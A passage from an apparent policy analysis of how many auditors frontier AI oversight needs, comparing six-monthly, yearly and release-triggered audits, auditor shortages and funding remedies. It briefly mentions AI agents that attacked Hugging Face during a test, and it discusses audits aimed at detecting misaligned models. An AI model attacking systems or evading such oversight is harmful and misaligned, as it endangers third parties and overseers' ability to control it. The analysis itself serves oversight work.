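Even with enough people, an auditor has to finish one audit before the next begins. METR says its *Frontier Risk Report* covered February and March and came out on 19 May, about seven weeks after the period ended. Seven weeks seems a fair allowance for analysis, writing and checking by the company, since the European platform auditors took nine to 13 weeks after their periods ended. The June draft then gives the developer up to 44 days, a little over six weeks, to respond.

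| Weeks | Light | Middle | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| Writing and checking the report | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Developer's responses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left over in a six-month cycle | 1 | 4 too few | 7 too few |
| Left over in a yearly cycle | 27 | 22 | 19 |

Only the light audit fits in a six-month cycle, and it leaves one week for repairs. Replacing a weak filter might take an afternoon, but rebuilding a monitoring system or changing how managers approve releases would take months. The next auditor would then find the work half done and repeat much of the same criticism.

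The steps can partly overlap. Auditors can draft the report while they are still interviewing, and a new audit can start before the developer has responded to the last report. But the developer's safety staff, who also have to fix the problems the audits find, would then be dealing with auditors almost all year. A permanent resident team would be better than two long visits a year with little time between them.

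The table leaves out the time needed to agree on access. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to admit evaluators, and OpenAI signed with its four assessors just over nine weeks later, on 16 November. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in the autumn. CNBC reports that the company cited breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that Balesni and one of the others believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A legal right of access would remove much of the negotiation, but probably not all of it, because both federal texts let the developer impose security conditions.

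### Six months, a year, or an event

The usual argument for six months is that models change fast. Anthropic released four in the second half of 2025: Claude Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. An auditor who arrived on 1 January would have reached them an average of 90 days after release, when Opus 4.1 already had a successor. CNBC wrote in October 2026 that new models were appearing faster than ever, so the count for a more recent half-year could well be higher.

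If releases are spread evenly, the average wait between a model's release and the next audit would be six months with yearly audits and three months with six-monthly ones. Three months is still a long time to leave a dangerous model unexamined. A review at each release, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would come much sooner.

Reviewing every release, however, would occupy 104 full-time staff if six developers each made eight releases a year and each review took 104 person-weeks. Reviewing only each developer's two most important releases a year would take 26. The regulator would therefore need a rule for which changes require a review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. Without a rule, the developer would decide, and it would be tempted to call a new model an update to avoid a review.

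Release can also be the wrong time to test a model. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want testing to start during training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time and had not been released as a product. METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for detecting misaligned models than assessments of one model at its public release.

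METR's argument supports a fixed calendar better than the speed of releases does, because a company can postpone a release or keep a model in-house but can't move a fixed audit date. Still, the argument does not favour six months over a year, and adding audit triggers for large training runs and for the first serious internal use of a model could serve the same purpose.

Auditors also need spare staff to investigate incidents, because nobody can schedule that work in advance. The investigations are small. Three investigators were enough for the OpenAI inquiry, and the Anthropic one was due to take eight weeks. But both companies turned to METR after the summer's incidents, and if regular audits had already booked all of METR's staff, an investigation or an audit would have had to wait.

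Yearly audits with triggers seem a better use of a given number of auditors. On the middle assumptions, auditing six developers yearly takes 65 people, and reviewing two releases a year at each takes another 26. The total of 91 is 39 fewer than the six-monthly cycle needs, which would leave a reserve for incidents. The one clear advantage of the six-monthly cycle is simplicity, because everyone knows when an audit is late, whereas lawyers can argue for months about whether a change was important enough to trigger one.

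### Whether scarce auditors would protect incumbents

If only a few firms can do the audits, established developers may benefit from the shortage. The conservative newsletter amuseonx makes this argument against the FRONTIER Act, imagining a town where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. It argues that such a shortage works like a ban, and that a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and wait out the delay, while a laboratory with 12 engineers can't.

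The small laboratory is a poor example, because neither federal text would require it to hire an auditor. Amuseonx concedes that the July bill reserves licensed assessments for the largest developers. An unfavourable audit would not by itself keep a model off the market. An emergency order under the bill could do so, and amuseonx is right that a small company might not survive one, but that is an objection to the emergency power rather than to audits.

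The danger is greater for a company just crossing a threshold. Khan calls audit requirements a tollbooth for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. Suppose a seventh developer passes $500 million in revenue under the June draft, when the licensed firms have just enough staff to audit the six already covered. The newcomer would break the law because it could not find an auditor, and the daily fines could take most of its revenue. Its rivals, which signed long contracts a year earlier, would pay nothing extra.

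Fixed costs make this worse. Two mid-sized audits a year would cost about $10.8 million, which is 2.2 per cent of revenue for a company taking in $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one taking in $20 billion. The smaller company would survive the expense, but the larger one would gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

Incumbents' support for the bill may add to the suspicion. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that he had met one of the sponsors to back the IVO provision. A company can support a rule both because it is good policy and because its rivals will find it harder to follow. Whether a newcomer could get an audit on the same terms matters more than Lehane's motives.

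Supporters of the bill expect the shortage to correct itself. King thinks a licensed market would attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital". The growth of Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, is some evidence for this. It went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But Vals AI tests how well models do industry tasks, which takes different skills from judging whether a company could lose control of a model. METR's trouble hiring, despite having the money, is better evidence about the supply of people who can do adequacy assessments. King is probably right about compliance auditors but too hopeful about adequacy assessors, at least for the first few years.

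### What could increase the supply

Subcontracting is the quickest remedy for a shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms lead audits and hire specialist organisations for particular parts, and that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. For example, an accounting firm could supply 20 people to check records, and METR or Apollo could supply five to examine the models.

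Subcontracting makes better use of existing experts but doesn't add to their number. Five licensed firms could each name the same four biologists in their applications, and officials would think they had five teams. The July bill would at least make applicants name their subcontractors, but officials should also ask how many weeks a year each person has promised to other firms.

Phased starts would reduce the number of auditors needed at almost no cost. If three developers had their light audits from January to March and the other three from April to June, the same 30 people could do all six and start again in July. Congress could also begin with yearly audits and shorten the interval only after officials confirmed that there were enough licensed staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners, which is a good reason not to fix the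 final frequency before the first audit.

Higher fees would draw some of the developers' staff into auditing, but would also make auditors more dependent on their clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" An industry levy in proportion to revenue would deal with both problems. Larger developers would lose the advantage of their size, and a regulator that controlled the money could assign an auditor to a newcomer that had failed to find one. METR might also take part if it decided that levy money did not count as money from the developers.

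Pooled funding of inspectors has a long history. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. This precedent is more encouraging about funding AI auditors than about how soon they could be ready, because boiler inspectors in 1865 already knew what a faulty boiler looked like.

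Public money would be most useful for training. Brundage and colleagues see universities as a large pool of possible auditors, because graduate students and professors have many of the technical skills needed. They propose extra training for academics and an accreditation scheme with a basic level and specialist endorsements. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. A tenth of that would train 100 people a year if training cost $100,000 a person, but the July bill provides no such money. In a related approach, the European Union appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan. Such a standing list would help a lead auditor find a virologist for three weeks.

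A course can teach someone to sample approval records in a few weeks, but it can't yet teach a settled method for judging whether safeguards are adequate. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. New assessors would therefore have to learn by working beside the few people who have tried to judge safeguards, which would take those people away from audits.

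Amuseonx's own remedies are modest and mostly good. It recommends publishing assessors' waiting times, giving written reasons when officials reject a licence applicant, and setting qualification standards that a newcomer with a different technical approach can meet. It also suggests letting developers carry valid evidence from one assessor to the next, so that changing firms does not mean repeating a year's work. Reusing logs and interview notes would save a lot of time, but the new assessor should still draw its own conclusions from them and ask the old one why the developer left.
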